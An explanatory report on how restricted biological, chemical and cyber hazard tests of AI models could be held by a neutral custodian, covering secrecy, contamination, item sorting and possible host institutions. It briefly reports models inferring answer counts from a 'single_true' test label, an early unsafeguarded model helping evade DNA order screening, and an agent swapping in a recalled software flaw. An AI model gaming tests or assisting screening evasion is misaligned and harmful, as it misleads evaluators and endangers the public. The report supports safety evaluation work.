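# Restricted-access custodians for biological, chemical and cyber hazard tests of AI models

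## Why hazard tests are hard to share

Before releasing the most capable AI models, the companies that train them, known as developers, run hazard tests to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network. Developers report the results in system cards, long documents published with each new model, and use the results to decide how heavily to guard it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, records the company's finding that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber ability, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI tightened its safeguards as a result.

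Developers often publish the results of hazard tests but keep much of the test material private, so the public has to take their word for the results. They do this because a question that checks whether a model can overcome an obstacle in weapon-making may also show a reader how to overcome it, and because published questions soon end up in the training data of later models. One proposed solution is to give the test questions to a single trusted custodian, which would run them on every developer's models.

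### A harmless example

Suppose a test covered yoghurt instead of viruses. One item might describe a cook who heats a litre of milk to 85°C, immediately stirs in a spoonful of live yoghurt, keeps the pot warm overnight and finds only milk in the morning. The model has to explain what went wrong. According to the answer key, the hot milk killed the bacteria, and the cook should have let it cool to about 43°C first. The model earns a point if it identifies the heat as the problem, but not if it blames the brand of yoghurt. Its score is the share of available points it earns over about a hundred such items.

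TroubleshootingBench is a private OpenAI test of 156 questions. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each, planting a subtle error and describing the failed result. Twelve independent experts took the test, and OpenAI set its warning line at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hazard tests of knowledge from tests of practical research tasks, tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and studies of whether people perform better with a model's help.

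A high score on a knowledge test shows that a model knows a good deal about a subject, but not whether it could guide a beginner through the practical work. The gap is wide in biology, where the work takes manual skill, equipment and a great deal of failed practice. Ho and Berg (2025) concluded in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little danger, but a good score is highly ambiguous. The best direct evidence on the gap is a randomised trial that Marshall and colleagues describe, in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without AI help. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from the AI, but it could easily have missed one because so many participants in both groups failed to finish, and there were signs of improvement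 on individual steps. It also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. This effort is called elicitation. Refusals are the most obvious obstacle. GPT-6 Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench rises from 48.44% to 63.46% once OpenAI adjusts for the questions the model declined to answer. Testers therefore often ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all of its refusals and filters removed.

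Test results also depend on the money and time allowed. For a task on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5.1 a two-hour tool budget and one million tokens (units of text), while its human comparison group had two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. The reviewers still agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of the company's higher chemical and biological threshold, but they could not tell from the published details how much ability the test had missed.

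### Two reasons for secrecy

The first reason is that the tests can pose an information hazard. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines this as a risk that arises when the spread of true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The answer in the yoghurt key is to cool the milk. A similar key for a dangerous pathogen would be a troubleshooting guide that experts have checked for accuracy.

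Leaving out the answers does not remove all the risk. Bostrom also described an attention hazard, the risk that comes from pointing at a potent idea, even one already in print. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of possible methods to consider and does not know which would work. Even a list of test topics would shorten that search if it came from specialists who have thought about the worst cases. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science used open-ended prompts to try to draw non-public information about biological threats out of a reduced-safeguard model. In November 2026, OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful insights, and released only the experts' general verdict that the model was weak at devising novel threats.

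Secrecy can misfire, too. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

The other reason for secrecy is contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers get into the text that models learn from. A model may then repeat an answer it could never have worked out, which makes its score misleading. In ExploitBench, a public cyber benchmark, the model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and tries to turn each into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra got full marks even at its lowest reasoning effort, and OpenAI believes the result may be artificially inflated. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and broke in with that instead. Public records of old flaws made this possible without a leaked answer key.

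The two problems have different causes, so a remedy for one can leave the other unsolved. Publishing the yoghurt item would harm no one, but it would still spoil the item as a test of the next model. OpenAI's newer biology tests reflect this. One asks the model to predict how well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells, and is based on measurements made with stand-in viruses that cannot reproduce. OpenAI judged that the underlying experiment posed minimal risk, but still used unreleased data.

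Newly written test items avoid contamination, but running them can produce dangerous new information. Because ExploitBench was contaminated, OpenAI built a private version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. During the test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI had to start reporting to the software's maintainers. Until the maintainers repair such flaws, a transcript of the test is more dangerous than the questions were.

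When a test item leaks into training data, testers can retire it and write another. They must still guard the old item if it concerns a pathogen, because it is no safer to read than it was when new.

### What developers do now

Each developer runs its own mixture of public benchmarks and private tests. Ho and Berg define a benchmark as a set of closed questions that a computer can grade. In June 2025 they counted the benchmarks among developers' biological evaluations and found four of ten for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (40%), two of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (50%), and four of five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%). These counts are so small that one extra test would have changed any of the percentages noticeably. Of the other five developers in the review, Meta said that it had run tests but gave almost no detail, and Ho and Berg found no published results from xAI, Mistral,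 Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The public benchmarks allowed comparison, but two of the three that developers used most were largely saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for their scores to distinguish them. Results from the private tests were hard to compare. For one of its trials, Anthropic defined "significant additional risk" as a fivefold improvement on a baseline of 25%, which comes to 125%, and its report did not say whether the scale ran past 100. Publishing the scale seems unlikely to have helped a terrorist. Ho and Berg accepted that some silence protects the public, but noted that developers often left out harmless details that readers need, such as how much elicitation they had done.

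OpenAI relied more on private test material in 2026. Its September system card introduced three biological tests built on unpublished laboratory data. The November card for GPT-6.2 added another, which Turner describes, using 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. Keeping this data private is a sensible defence against contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tests for mistakes, which do occur. While reviewing transcripts of an older protein test, OpenAI found that some versions of the model had worked out how many correct answers each question had, because a label in the test software contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI disclosed the fault, which an outsider with only the scores could not have found, and retired the test.

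Anthropic's judgements on chemical and biological risk rely more on people. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 noted that the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The margin for error is also shrinking. Anthropic concluded that the earlier Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for previous models.

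OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on the cyber test ExploitBench, and these are among the few results that readers can compare between the two companies. But OpenAI thinks its own model's training has compromised the test.

Independent testers fill part of the gap. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, runs the same tests on models from several developers. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives that model a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories, against 21.6% for human experts, and plots it on the same chart as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. SecureBio also tested whether the model would help users evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier models had refused all of these requests, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters switched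 off, refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all.

That is a good argument for outside testing, but the arrangement depends on each developer agreeing to take part. Anthropic gave outside reviewers access to Mythos 5.1 for several other kinds of risk but disclosed no such review for chemical and biological weapons.

### What a custodian would do

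A custodian holds restricted test items so that developers and researchers need not keep their own copies. It runs the items on several developers' models under the same conditions and with comparable elicitation, then reports the results, sharing more with some audiences than with others. Proposals going back to 2023 call it an escrow body, a consortium or a trusted evaluator.

The most immediate benefit of a custodian would be comparable results. In 2025 Ho and Berg could not say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial, although the two companies' models were about equally capable overall. A custodian that ran the same trial on both companies' models would show how they compare.

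A shared custodian would mean fewer copies of dangerous material. If five developers each write a set of questions about the hardest steps in making a pathogen, each must protect its own set from thieves and careless staff. With one custodian, there is only one set to protect, though a thief who got in would find everything in the same place.

Custodians would also reduce how much developers evaluate their own models. As Ho and Berg point out, a developer has some incentive to test weakly or to report less than it found, because a worrying result brings extra restrictions and delay. A custodian has no product to release, but it may have other reasons to please the companies whose models it tests, especially if they pay for the work or can withdraw access.

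Containment is the first of four things a custodian has to balance. The custodian must prevent leaks of both the test items and the models' output, such as the two previously unknown software flaws that GPT-6 Astra found.

Testers still have reason to publish some details, because the public cannot judge a result without knowing roughly what the test measured and how hard the testers tried. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting such details in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

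To check a result by repeating the test, a second party needs the test items, and giving more people access to them weakens containment. Without this replication, a mistake like the "single_true" label could distort every developer's score, and the agreement between the scores would make the mistake harder to notice.

The last difficulty is the custodian's own capacity and neutrality. It needs virologists, chemists and security researchers to write new test items as old ones stop being useful, and enough computing power to test models properly. It also has to stay independent of the developers whose cooperation it relies on, and it has to work quickly. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. A custodian for the whole industry would have to meet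 several developers' release dates, sometimes in the same month.

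## Deciding which test items to restrict

Much of a hazard test is ordinary science or computing, and restricting that material would keep outsiders from finding mistakes without making anyone safer. A custodian therefore has to sort the test items, and to start early, because a dangerous item is a hazard as soon as someone writes it down.

### Four questions for each item

The makers of existing test sets have each dealt with part of this problem. Together, their choices suggest four questions that writers can ask about a one-line description of an item before drafting the item itself.

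1. Does the question itself reveal something dangerous? It can do so by naming a promising idea, with no answer attached. The writers should look for a harmless stand-in. If none exists, the custodian can hold the item when the idea is already in print, but nobody should write it when the idea is new.
2. Does only the answer reveal something dangerous? If the yoghurt item were about a pathogen, the custodian would restrict the key but could show the question to more people.
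3. Does the whole set map a route to harm? Items that are harmless singly can add up to a checklist. The custodian then holds back enough of them to break the route.
4. Does the item need secrecy only against contamination? The custodian keeps it private while the test is in use and publishes it afterwards.

An item that gets four noes can be public from the start.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is a set of computer-based tasks on handling DNA. One task asks a model to get round the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The paper leaves out that prompt to reduce the risk of drawing attention to the idea. BioTIER, by Marshall and colleagues, tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer harmless ones. Most of the 52 models they tested answered every prompt on one dangerous theme. The paper identifies that theme only by a code, presumably because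 the name would tell an attacker where models are unguarded.

Test developers can avoid creating a dangerous answer key by leaving out model answers, as in the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, a set of open-ended prompts about bacterial weapons. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* that this lowers the information hazard of naming real high-risk bacteria in the prompts. Without model answers, however, a computer cannot mark the responses. In their pilot, 15 experts rated 200 to 400 responses each.

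A coarse marking scheme gives up some detail to avoid revealing hazardous information. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-participant trial that tested whether an AI model called Beam helps novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. The developer designed the trial's 14 pass-or-fail indicators so that the marking scheme would not itself be an information hazard.

Public models already answer many dangerous questions, but an expert-checked answer key still deserves more protection than the question because it removes doubt about whether an answer is correct. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, gave a substantive response to 379 of the 398 BioTIER prompts that models should refuse from ordinary users. Marshall and colleagues did not assess whether those responses were correct, and a novice who received one could not tell.

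The danger of a whole set is harder to judge. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, point out that a model could fail 75% of a test's questions and still be dangerous if the 25% it answered amounted to fairly complete instructions for one task. They were writing about scores, but the same is true of leaks, because a thief needs only the items that together explain a task. Such items also make a better test. Liu and colleagues recommend tasks that match the steps of a path to harm, because testers can then estimate whether a model could manage the whole path. The more of the path a set covers, the more it needs protection as a set.

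### What the makers of real test sets did

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is the most open of the well-known sets. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* because they thought private tests were holding back research on reducing misuse. Academics and consultants wrote its multiple-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as potentially sensitive. Two further experts then checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

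Publishing the test led to corrections within weeks. According to the project's update notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, one outside reader found a fault in how the answer options for the cyber questions were shuffled. Staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI pointed out biology questions with too little potential for misuse to belong in the test, and the team removed them. Both companies had a commercial interest in the test, but anyone could check the disputed questions and judge the complaints.

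SecureBio made the opposite choice for its Virology Capabilities Test. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. Although the test is private, its makers also excluded a small part of virology that they judged too hazardous. The test covers standard techniques that researchers use every day for good purposes, and SecureBio stresses that it does not measure hazardousness as such.

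In a few cases, several AI models consistently disagreed with the Virology Capabilities Test's answer key. Either the models made the same mistake or the key is wrong, and only people with access to the questions can find out which. Everyone else can see the scores, which SecureBio posts on a public dashboard.

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has three versions of the same prompts. One names the bacteria and the places, another leaves the bacterium blank, and the last leaves both blank for the tester to fill in before running it. A custodian could store the last version separately from the list of substitutions, so that a thief would need both.

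The table also includes BioTIER, whose makers withheld a separate set of prompts to detect contamination. The entries on access to the virology and bacterial tests come from *Latest from the FMF*, an update from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body that supported both tests.

| Test set | Size | What it measures | Who may see the items | How to get them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
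| WMDP | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | Knowledge close to dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking | Anyone | Download |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions, 221 with an image | Troubleshooting in virology laboratories | Safety teams, regulators, academic researchers in the field | Contact SecureBio |
| ABC-Bench | 3 tasks, with up to 10 variations each | Designing DNA fragments, evading order checks, programming a laboratory robot | Developers, safety researchers, policymakers | Contact SecureBio |
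| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | 1,010 open-ended prompts | Help with the technical and practical stages of a bacterial attack | The makers and their chosen experts | Release to follow an information hazard review |
| BioTIER | 542 prompts | Refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones | Organisations with a legitimate need to test models | Contact SecureBio |

Policies for the middle rows depend on someone at SecureBio deciding which applicants count as legitimate. That works for a few dozen applicants who mostly know each other, but a rejected applicant has no obvious way to appeal.

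### Harmless stand-ins

A proxy task tests a harmless skill that stands in for a dangerous one. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into green (general science that models should keep), yellow (knowledge close to a hazard) and red (the hazard itself). WMDP's questions cover only yellow knowledge and relate to red knowledge in one of three ways. For example, a tester who wants to know whether someone could break into a bank vault could ask them how combination locks work (a precursor, which the burglar must learn first), give them an office safe to open (a neighbour, similar but less sensitive), or check whether they can disconnect one alarm (a component of the whole job).

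The best evidence that public questions can stand in for restricted ones comes from Li and colleagues, who kept 122 biology questions as a private comparison set because experts had flagged them as sensitive. They tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on both sets, then trained much of the hazardous knowledge out of the models and tested them again. On the public biology questions, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi-34B's from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would earn 25%. Scores on the private questions were similar to those on the public ones before and after this training.

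That is encouraging for tests of knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence about practical skill, because both sets used the same multiple-choice format and the two models are small by 2026 standards. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that, as with other knowledge tests, a low score is more informative than a high one.

Many test writers use a less dangerous relative as a stand-in for a notorious pathogen. Ackerman and colleagues object that a model has learned about the two from different kinds of text. Less laboratory work has been published on a tightly controlled bacterium than on a common laboratory one, but more has been written about its history as a weapon. A model might therefore do better or worse on the real organism than on the stand-in, and its score on the stand-in will not show which.

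Proxy tasks also don't test the work between the steps they include. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* calls ABC-Bench's three tasks "informative proxy steps", and they cover a narrow part of what an attacker would need. All the models outscored the median human expert on all three tasks, but SecureBio declined to conclude that AI had definitely lowered the barrier to making a weapon.

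One practical advantage of proxies is that models are more willing to attempt them than realistic tasks. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models refused ABC-Bench's task on evading order checks every time, even though Liu and colleagues had worded it to conceal its purpose. Refusals were rare on the robot task. The closer an item comes to the real hazard, the more the tester needs a reduced-safeguard model to get any score.

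*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) gives models hazardous design tasks rather than proxies, in eight categories drawn from sources such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the EU AI Act. It is meant to measure how much more dangerous a model becomes when it can use specialised biological design software, which a quiz cannot show. That is a fair reason to use hazardous tasks, and it is also the best argument for a custodian, because most hazard tests could be public if proxies were good enough.

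### How the fields differ

A test item about a software flaw can have a release date. While computers still have the flaw, a working attack is extremely dangerous. In one respect it is more dangerous than a biological answer key because, as Li and colleagues note, people with far less skill can use an attack once someone packages it into a ready-made tool. After the software's maker has issued a fix and most users have installed it, publishing the item does little harm. The custodian should still allow for machines that rarely get updates, such as hospital equipment. Some general techniques for finding flaws will also remain useful after any particular flaw is fixed.

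Restricted biology items have no date when the restriction can end, because a method for growing a pathogen does not stop working. A new vaccine might reduce the harm, but a custodian cannot count on one, so its restricted biology items accumulate.

There is little work on chemical test items. The Virology Capabilities Test, ABC-Bench and the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark all leave out chemistry. WMDP has about 400 chemistry questions, on subjects from general knowledge to purification, and all of them are public. Li and colleagues found that the hazard varied widely within a single chemical topic, so they wrote questions close to the boundary of what was sensitive without crossing it. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their sorting scheme for biology could extend to chemistry, but they have not yet tried it. Until someone does, a custodian would do best to treat chemical items like biological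 ones, because a recipe for a toxic compound also stays usable indefinitely.

### Borrowing a scheme from elsewhere

BioTIER already sorts its prompts by risk, which gives a scale for deciding what to restrict. Its highest category, Catastrophe Avoidance, has 249 prompts on a narrow set of the most dangerous topics. Marshall and colleagues want developers to remove this material from training data and have models refuse to provide it to anyone except researchers checking that the removal worked. The next category has 149 prompts on research with real scientific uses and notable potential for misuse, which they say models should answer for verified scientists. The remaining 144 prompts cover harmless biology, including basic facts about risky subjects, and they say models should always answer these.

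These categories describe what a model may tell a user, so they fit answer keys better than questions. A custodian could keep the keys for the highest category to itself, share those for the middle category with vetted testers, and publish the rest once contamination no longer matters. Experts must still assign each item to a category. Marshall and colleagues required three rounds of review and a consensus for every prompt, and they concede the thresholds remain a matter of judgement.

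Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose a different scale, for the data that developers use to train biological AI models. It has five Biosecurity Data Levels:

- BDL-0 covers the great majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- BDL-1 covers data that would teach a model the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Users need managed access, with logs and limits on downloads.
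- BDL-2 covers traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families likely to cause pandemics in animals. Users must prove their identity.
- BDL-3 covers traits such as transmissibility, for families likely to infect humans. Users need approval for each use.
- BDL-4 covers changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms. Users must pass screening beforehand.

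At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a locked-down computer system that runs their code on the data and releases only checked results. A custodian works on the same principle, with the model sent to the test items. Bloomfield and colleagues also want clear rules, a neutral body to apply them, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, all of which would help an applicant who is refused access to a virology test. Their proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, which is a good reason for a custodian to re-sort its items from time to time too.

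The levels themselves are a poor fit for test items. They rank data by what an AI model could learn from it in bulk, whereas a custodian has to worry about what a person could learn from a single item. A table with thousands of measurements of viral proteins might be valuable for training but useless to a terrorist. An answer key that explains why an experiment failed is too short to teach a model much but could save an attacker months. The levels above zero cover only viruses, not bacteria, chemicals or software, and only newly created data, whereas many test questions draw on published methods. The levels also ignore contamination, so a harmless item would rank as BDL-0 and lose the secrecy it needs as a test.

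Even for training data, the levels are provisional. They are based on evidence such as the finding that ESM3, an AI model of proteins, did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its training data left out viral proteins. But some models predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the scheme if that proved general.

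The two uses overlap when a test item is itself new pathogen data. OpenAI's test on how well bat coronaviruses enter cells is probably an example, because BDL-2 lists measurements of which hosts and tissues a virus can infect. OpenAI saw minimal risk in the underlying experiment, so a custodian that received the data would need a rule for choosing between OpenAI's assessment and the BDL-2 listing.

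### Sorting 500 invented items

Suppose that a custodian receives one-line proposals for 500 items. The numbers are made up, but they show where the costs fall.

Reviewers find that 45 of the proposed questions would be dangerous to read. Writers replace 15 of these with harmless stand-ins and leave 20 unwritten. The custodian restricts the other 10, which concern ideas already in print.

That leaves 470 items, including the stand-ins. In 90 of them only the answer is dangerous, so the custodian restricts those too. It also restricts 40 that are harmless individually but together describe a single route to harm. The remaining 340 need to be kept secret only to prevent contamination, if at all. The custodian publishes 60 of them immediately as examples and the other 280 when it retires them.

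Suppose that one written item in 20 has a fault, such as a wrong answer key. The 480 written items would then contain 24 faults. While the test is in use, outsiders can examine only the 60 examples and could expect to find three. After the harmless items are retired, outsiders could find 17 of the 24, but by then developers may have relied on the faulty scores for a year or more. Only the custodian and the people it trusts could ever find the other seven.

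A more cautious custodian might also restrict 120 harmless items because they share topics with dangerous ones. An even stricter one might refuse to write any item that is dangerous on its own, which would remove the 10 restricted questions and the 90 with dangerous answers.

| Policy | Public now or later | Restricted | Never written | Faults outsiders could eventually find | Faults only trusted testers could find |
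|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four questions | 340 | 140 | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| Also restrict harmless items on the same topics | 220 | 260 | 20 | 11 | 13 |
| Also leave dangerous items unwritten | 220 | 160 | 120 | 11 | 8 |

Restricting the neighbouring topics prevents the public from finding six more faults. It gives some protection against attention hazard, but very little if the topics already appear in textbooks. The custodian can restore some of the public's ability to check the test by publishing labels in place of the text. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to risky biomedical requests, codes every item by subject, scenario and style of wording, and keeps the codes and scores available after removing sensitive details. Readers can then redo the statistics and see whether one topic accounts for most of a model's score, but they still cannot spot a wrong answer key.

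Some of the rest can be published later. If 30 of the 90 dangerous answers are attacks on particular software flaws, the custodian can publish them after users have installed the fixes, which shrinks the restricted group under the four questions from 140 to 110.

In the table, the strictest policy leaves the fewest dangerous items to steal and only eight faults out of public view, but it removes the 100 items that test the dangerous abilities most directly. A custodian that adopted it would have to estimate those abilities from proxies, and no second tester could check the estimate, because there would be no items to run.

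## Choosing who holds the tests and keeping it neutral

The organization that hosts the 140 restricted items in that example will know which models are dangerous before the public does, and its findings could delay a product worth billions of dollars. Developers and governments will therefore both have reasons to pressure it. The host will also need both knowledge of what real attackers are trying to do, much of which governments keep secret, and access to unreleased models, which companies control, and few organizations have both.

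### Four kinds of host

A civilian government institute is funded by taxes and has no product to sell. The main examples are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues credit such institutes with good information security, independence from AI companies and access to classified information. They list two drawbacks: the institutes are expensive, and work done inside government doesn't build up outside evaluators.

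An institute like this may have no power to make a company hand over a model. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it has more money and better connections. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

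A security agency knows the most about real attackers, and already has cleared staff and secure computers. It would still need access to companies' models, which companies now grant testers at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, 2026). Companies would probably find an intelligence agency harder to refuse than other testers. But the agency might favour its own operations. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it could have its own uses for a software flaw found in a test.

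A consortium that includes developers can draw on its members for models, staff and money. The usual comparison in the US is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms at their expense, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. As Nguyen and colleagues describe the plan, companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the US. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. A consortium has an incentive to go easy on the members who pay for it, and it might write rules that are cheaper for a large company to meet than for a new competitor.

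An independent nonprofit can specialise, as SecureBio has done with virology, but it cannot compel anyone. Few nonprofits see government secrets, though RAND, a research institute, has done classified work for decades. Many nonprofits are small, and some depend on contracts with the companies they test. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (September 2023) listed the outside evaluators they knew of. They judged that only RAND had a strong record of objective research, and that the others testing frontier models had strong ties to the developers. They conceded that some of these ties are hard to avoid because people with the right skills often know each other.

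| Host | Secret threat information | Power to obtain models | Funding | Whom it might favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian government institute | Some, through cleared staff and other agencies | Voluntary agreements | Taxes | The government of the day and its country's companies |
| Security agency | The most | Voluntary agreements, with more pressure behind them | Taxes | Its own operations |
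| Consortium including developers | None, unless a government clears its staff | Members' promises | Members' fees | Its members, over newcomers and the public |
| Independent nonprofit | Little, with exceptions such as RAND | None | Donations, grants and contracts | Its largest funder |

No row is good in every column, so most of the serious proposals combine two or more kinds of host.

### The 2023 consortium proposal

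Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of evaluators, developers and governments to prevent a race to the bottom. If each developer picks and pays its own evaluator, the most lenient evaluators win the most business and the others have to relax their standards to compete. The consortium would act as an intermediary between the three groups, set standards quickly, and advise regulators, partly by certifying evaluators.

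A developer would apply to the consortium before training a large model. The consortium would class the model as "fringe" if it was about as large as earlier models that testers already understand, and as "frontier" otherwise. It would assign each frontier model to certified evaluators according to their strengths, and each evaluator would write a report recommending approval or rejection. Evaluators would compete for a limited number of certificates rather than for customers. The consortium would fix the price of each type of evaluation so that some evaluators would still find it worthwhile to test for less popular risks.

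Developers could join, but any member with a real or perceived conflict of interest would be passive, taking no part in making decisions or writing standards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also considered hiding evaluators' identities from developers, so that an evaluator could reject a model without risking future work. They doubted this was realistic in such a small field.

The price-fixing might be illegal. US antitrust law covers nonprofits too, and the proposal relies on regulators granting an exception. Funding is also unresolved. Developers could pay fees, but that brings back the conflict of interest. Governments could pay, but they could also threaten to withdraw the money. The most promising model in the paper is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state pays in proportion to its national income and has one vote. Members that pay more have occasionally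 tried to get more influence, but have mostly failed.

The consortium would have left the testing to the evaluators it certified, so it would not have been a custodian. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that no single organisation could produce a complete and reliable set of evaluations while the science was so young, and that the best protection was several different evaluators whose work overlapped. This is a serious objection to a single custodian, but each additional evaluator is another place from which a dangerous answer key could leak. One way to get some overlap while limiting that risk would be to keep the items on the custodian's machines and have certified teams come to them. The assignment of evaluators, the fixed prices and the passive membership would still work.

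The plan's international design suits restricted items less well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted to recruit researchers worldwide, without national security rules or limits on non-citizens. Items based on one country's secrets could not go to such a body. They accept that a national consortium would be easier to set up and have more power to enforce its decisions.

### Matching the host to the test

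The memo by Thurnherr and colleagues starts from the test instead of the institution. It covers who should write each test, and considers four arrangements: a government institute works alone, works with contractors, or pays outsiders to work independently, or else the AI company writes the test itself. The memo announces nine criteria for choosing between them and sets out eight, four about the risk and four about the method:

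- How rare is the subject expertise that the test needs?
- Does writing it require classified information or a security clearance?
- Could the harm come soon, with no adequate test available yet?
- How much damage could the risk do, and does the writer have good reason to prevent it?
- How much access to a particular model does the writer need?
- How much will the test cost to develop?
- How much skill does it take to get the best out of a model?
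- Could a public body tell whether the finished test works?

A decision-maker first uses these criteria to find out who is capable of writing the test, then chooses the most suitable candidate based on speed and independence from the companies. A candidate that is not independent can still be suitable if it meets the last criterion, that outsiders can easily check the test. Suppose a dairy company sold an AI cooking assistant and also wrote the yoghurt test. It would have a reason to make the questions easy, but any cook could check the answer key overnight with a litre of milk. Outsiders cannot easily check a test about a dangerous pathogen, so the writer's independence matters much more there.

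Thurnherr and colleagues would have government write a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because the test may need classified information and extensive access to the model. For studies of how much a model helps people misuse public biological information, and for cyber tests that need only ordinary access to a model, they favor funding several outside groups and perhaps also requiring companies to produce tests that others can verify.

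They also warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, since many biological tests concern unclassified laboratory methods and troubleshooting. By that reasoning, a security agency would need to hold only a small part of a custodian's collection.

A custodian's independence probably matters more when it runs a test and interprets the answers than when it writes the test. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research by Merlin Stein and colleagues on nine auditing regimes in other industries. Governments, or auditors they appointed, tended to be more involved where the risks were high and the information was sensitive, although too much involvement could make a regime less efficient. Restricted hazard tests involve both high risks and sensitive information.

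### The AI Threat Fusion Center

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for bringing government secrets and company models together. Rebecca Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction. She wrote it a month after the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, 2026. Anthropic disputed the decision and restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman called the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along. She expects the next crisis to involve biology, where industry and government have no established way of sharing information.

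Hersman proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center. Government would supply intelligence about who is trying to misuse AI and how, and companies would report suspicious activity and what their models can do. The center would also conduct classified evaluations of frontier models and judge whether releasing particular data would be an information hazard. It would start with biology and add other subjects later.

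Companies and government would govern the center jointly, so that information and benefits flow both ways. Hersman would model its legal structure on the US National Counterterrorism Center, which has a written mandate, formal oversight and rules to protect information about Americans. The new center would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law, and companies would not hand over proprietary information or logs that identify users.

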